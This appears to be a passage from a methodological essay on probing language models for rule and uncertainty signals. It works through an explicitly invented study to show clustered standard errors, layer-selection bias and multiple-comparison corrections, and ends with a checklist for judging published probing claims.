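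*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related measure. The researchers ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, and read the probability of "yes" from several layers and tokens before it answers. For Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), this predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.647 on trivia and 0.607 on science questions. Reading only the last layer and token did about as well, at 0.649 and 0.613. The study included only questions with definite answers, so it covers only the left column of the design. A model might also say "no" about Pell because it can't tell which reading to apply, and the score wouldn't distinguish this from unfamiliarity with Pell.

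A simple safeguard is to put the object's name before the rule in the prompt. The hidden state at the name then can't depend on the rule, so a familiarity signal read there can't reflect doubt about the rule. Any signal of that doubt has to appear after the rule.

### Objections to dividing uncertainty in two

Several researchers argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty isn't fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which seems purely random until someone knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it lands. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* makes the same point about classification. Two classes may overlap when a model has only one feature and become separable when it gets a second. If a model learns only the colours of objects whose labels also depend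 on size, its doubt about the labels is irreducible in that setting but becomes reducible once size is available.

*Position* (2025) cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were about as good at detecting unusual inputs as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although this is supposed to be an epistemic task. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty were just as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagree, which is supposed to be an aleatoric task. These results make it hard to maintain that the two kinds of estimate measure different things.

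One response is to use more categories of uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of sampling an answer. This suits language models better than grouping an ambiguous rule with random variation in the output. But it still doesn't distinguish ambiguity in the rule from ambiguity in the description of the item, as when a sentence leaves unclear whether Tavo or Brill is red.

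*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defends the distinction on practical grounds, since an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous and look something up when it lacks knowledge. It also cites Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who found that small probes could separate questions nobody can answer from those a larger model can answer. So the distinction can be observed even if its boundary depends on the setting.

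These objections apply to the labels more than to the experiment. Whether Pell's bit of entropy is aleatoric depends on what one holds fixed, but we can observe whether clarifying the rule removes it and describing Pell does not. Reporting which sentence removed the doubt is therefore safer than reporting an amount of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

### Filling all four cells

None of these studies fills all four cells with a rule and items that the experimenter controls. Hou and colleagues show examples of every combination of high and low ambiguity and ignorance. For instance, a question about the lowest number on the FM dial is ambiguous because it names no country, while a question about a royal proclamation is clear but hard for the model. But they sorted these examples by the uncertainty their method measured, so the examples illustrate the method without testing it. AmbigInst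 varies the instruction but keeps the items easy, while Ferrando and colleagues and Brzezinka vary the items but keep the question clear.

With invented objects, a researcher could carry out the full design by randomly choosing which objects the training text describes, then asking the model about all of them by name under the same rule. Random assignment matters because famous things differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often they appear in training.

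Pell is large and Tavo is small, so a probe that separates their cells may be detecting size rather than doubt. Clarifying the rule removes the doubt about Pell without changing its size. A probe for doubt should then give Pell and Tavo the same reading, while a probe for size would still separate them. The probe for doubt should also work on Dorv and Lusk once the prompt describes them, even though both names are new to the model.

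## A worked study with numbers

The study in this section and all its data are invented. The section works through the coloured objects example from design to conclusion, with enough detail to check each calculation.

### Design and results

The researchers invent 240 objects, 60 of each type, with random names and sizes. They write each rule cue in five wordings, such as "judge by colour" and "accept only red things". They then pair every object with every wording of both rules, which gives 240 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 prompts.

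They set aside 80 objects, 20 of each type, and fine-tune a 32-layer language model on the other 160 under both rules. The held-out objects are therefore new to both the model and the probes. Half of them, 20 red squares and 20 blue rounds, are conflict items. The model answers 98 per cent of the 800 held-out prompts correctly.

All the probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The first, a rule-identity probe, is trained only on red round objects and blue square ones, so that neither the verdict nor the object reveals the rule. It scores 0.96 on held-out objects. It averages 0.90 when trained on four wordings of each rule and tested on the fifth, with each wording held out in turn.

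The second probe learns the verdict from colour-rule prompts. The researchers then freeze it and score it against the shape-rule labels of the held-out objects:

| Layer | Conflict items | Items where the rules agree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 26 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

### Reading the scores

At layer 6, the scores fit the colour row of the prediction table and not a remembered answer, which would give about 0.5 on new objects. Real probes can also fall this far below chance. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.981 when the statements were affirmative and 0.079 when they were negated.

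The layer 6 result has two other possible explanations. The model might compute the colour rule's answer whatever the instruction says, and the probe might be detecting that answer. Changing the colour rule to "accept if blue" would test this, because the inputs' redness would stay the same while the rule's answer would reverse. Or the probe might be detecting the word "red" rather than the colour. Descriptions that use words such as "crimson" instead would test this.

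At layer 26 the scores fit a verdict signal. The probe can't have learned roundness, because shape and verdict are uncorrelated in its training data. A probe that had learned an accidental combination of colour and rule cue, "red" under the colour rule and "not red" under the shape rule, would also do well on conflict items, but it would get nearly every red round and blue square wrong, and this probe scores 0.95 on those. However, the answer words never change in this design, so the signal could be the word the model is about to produce.

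The rule-identity probe is the hardest to interpret. Its score of 0.90 on new wordings makes it unlikely that the probe relies only on particular words, but it might detect the meaning of the instruction rather than the rule the model applies. The model answered only 16 held-out prompts wrongly, which is too few to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Forty objects or two hundred prompts

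The 40 conflict items, in five wordings each, give 200 prompts under the shape rule. The probe at layer 26 is right on 176 of them. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of its accuracy would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.023

But they aren't independent. Suppose the probe is right in all five wordings for 33 of the objects. Of the other seven, it is right in one wording for four objects, in two wordings for two, and in three wordings for one. All 24 errors then come from these seven objects, presumably because something about their names or sizes misleads the probe in most wordings.

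The *design effect* measures how much this clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per object, and *ρ* is the within-item correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between objects. For these counts *ρ* is about 0.6, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 200 prompts carry about as much information as 200 / 3.4 = 59 independent ones, and the standard error rises to √(0.88 × 0.12 / 59) = 0.042.

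A simpler method is to average the five results for each object and then calculate the standard error of the 40 averages. This gives 0.043, almost the same answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for models that answer each question several times, and gives a general formula for clustered questions. In one of its real examples, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. This is a design effect of about 3.5, close to the invented one. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one.

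By the same formula, adding conflict items reduces the error more than adding wordings. Doubling the conflict items to 80 would lower the error from 0.042 to 0.030, while doubling the wordings to ten per rule would lower it only to 0.041. Even with unlimited wordings, 40 conflict items would give no more precision than 40 / 0.6, or about 67, independent prompts.

### Why the objects are a sample

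The 40 held-out conflict items are a sample, even though the researchers tested all of them, because any claim about a rule also covers inputs that the model has never seen. If the claim concerned only those 40 items, there would be nothing to estimate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, likewise treats the data as a sample if the classifier will ever face texts beyond the ones at hand.

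Psycholinguists know the mistake from Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), a critique of how psychologists analysed experiments on language. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) explains it with two titles for the same imaginary paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Researchers prefer the second, but they can justify it only with an analysis that allows for differences between individual nouns and between individual verbs.

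The consequences can be large. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain-scan data, treating the stimuli as a sample, and found that the usual method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most of the datasets. In extreme cases, Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

The sample represents only objects that the researchers' procedure could have generated. It consists of forty small and large objects with random names, so it supports no conclusion about "crimson" ones.

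Forty is also a small number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50, because clustered standard errors tend to come out too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against intervals that assume a normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Anglin's remedy is to reduce the effective sample a little further, here from 59 to 55, and use the Wilson interval, which behaves better for proportions near 0 or 1. The results for the invented study are:

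| Layer | Score | 95% interval, prompts independent | 95% interval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 26 | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.94 |

The row for layer 6 assumes the same correlation of 0.6. Both adjusted intervals easily exclude 0.5, so the main interpretation still holds, though a finer claim might not. If the researchers had required in advance that a verdict signal score above 0.80, only the naive interval would meet that standard.

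The adjusted intervals are approximate. Anglin's simulations used a correlation of about 0.1, much lower than 0.6, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent data a first-order heuristic. The intervals also don't account for variation in the probe itself, which would be slightly different if it were trained on a different set of objects.

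The wordings are also a sample. Suppose the five held-out wordings behind the average of 0.90 scored 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.74. With only five scores, a rough 95 per cent interval for the average over new wordings runs from 0.79 to 1, regardless of how many objects each score covers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a crossed random-effects model, which estimates variation from several sources at once. With five wordings, though, its estimate of the variation between wordings would be very uncertain.

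### Choosing two layers out of 32

The researchers reported scores for layers 6 and 26 out of 32. If they had scored every layer on the held-out objects and picked the most striking results, both scores would probably be too extreme, because the most extreme of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this bias in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the peak layer beat the output layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a negligible bias from tuning its probes for correct answers, but the check it describes re-selected only the number of dimensions, not the layer.

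The safest remedy is to choose layers without using the held-out objects. The researchers could train probes on 120 of the 160 training objects, pick the layers using the other 40, and then score the 80 held-out objects. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly chooses its layer by cross-validation on training data, keeping paired prompts together.

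A claim about which layers carry a signal needs a further correction, because with 32 tests at the 5 per cent level, 1.6 layers should pass by chance on average even if none carries the signal. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positives by requiring each *p*-value to be below 0.05 / 32, or about 0.0016. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it instead limits the expected share of positives that are false. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.05 / 32, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

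Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their tests depend on each other. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid under some kinds of dependence but not all. When *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) applied a stricter version that allows for any kind, only 254 of 2,707 positive results in one experiment remained. The paper's conclusion about early training still held, but a later effect did not.

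Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels avoids the problem. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within pairs of statements, reran the scan over 29 layers and recorded the best AUROC each time. The best scores averaged 0.588, and 5 per cent of them exceeded 0.664. The peak with the original labels was 0.938. A peak of 0.65 would have meant little, because it is within the range that shuffled labels often produce.

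In the invented study, the shuffle has to move all of an object's prompts together. The shuffle also matters more than you would expect from the standard errors, because shuffled labels will sometimes match colour slightly by chance. Colour gives the wrong answer on every conflict item under the shape rule, so a probe that picks up even a little colour could score well away from 0.5.

The researchers should also run their scan on an untrained copy of the model, because shuffling the labels doesn't show what an untrained network would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that uncorrected tests on a language model with random weights found signals that correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.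 Such a correction would remove the weak correlations in the random model, but not effects that are well above chance and just as large in a random network as in a trained one.

### Three results that would change the conclusion

Suppose the model had correctly answered 99 per cent of prompts about the training objects but only 55 per cent of the shape-rule prompts about held-out conflict items. It would probably have memorised each combination of object and rule, and the claim that it applies the rules to new objects would fail. The colour signal at layer 6 and the rule-identity score might not change, because the colour and the rule would both still be given in the prompt.

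If the probe's score at layer 26 fell towards 0.5, that would fit a verdict signal in a model that was now guessing. If the score stayed at 0.88, the probe could match the model's own answers on at most 67 per cent of the prompts (55 where both are right and 12 where both are wrong). It would then be reading a correct answer that the model contains but fails to give, rather than the model's verdict.

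If a twin trained on random labels gave the same probe scores, that would be unsurprising at layer 6. But at layer 26 it would undermine the interpretation of the signal as the model's verdict, because the twin's answers about new objects have nothing to do with either rule. The signal might instead be left over from pretraining.

Finally, suppose the researchers patch in the rule signal from colour-rule prompts while the model is applying the shape rule. The verdict changes on 85 per cent of conflict items, as it should, but also on 80 per cent of the items where the rules agree, where a change of rule would not affect the verdict. The patch more likely reverses "accept" and "reject", which has the same effect on conflict items as a change of rule. This result would overturn the claim that the patched signal carries the rule, but would not affect the probe scores.

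### A checklist for published claims

- **The claim.** Does the paper claim that a probe can decode the rule, that the signal generalises, or that the model uses it? Only an intervention supports the last.
- **Conflict items.** Look for a separate score on inputs where the rules disagree, in both directions, and another on inputs where they agree.
- **New items.** Were the test items new to the model, or only to the probe? Check whether paraphrases and near-duplicates stayed on one side of the split.
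- **Rival signals.** A rule probe needs new cue wordings and balanced verdicts. A verdict probe needs answer words that change meaning.
- **Comparisons.** Chance is a low bar. An untrained network, a text-only classifier and a twin trained on random labels are harder to beat.
- **Sample size.** Find the number of items as well as the number of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each. The share of harmful responses can't be worked out from those figures.
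- **Layer choice.** If the paper reports the best layer, it should have chosen that layer on other data or repeated the whole search with shuffled labels.
- **Side effects.** After an intervention, the verdicts that the new rule leaves unchanged should stay the same.
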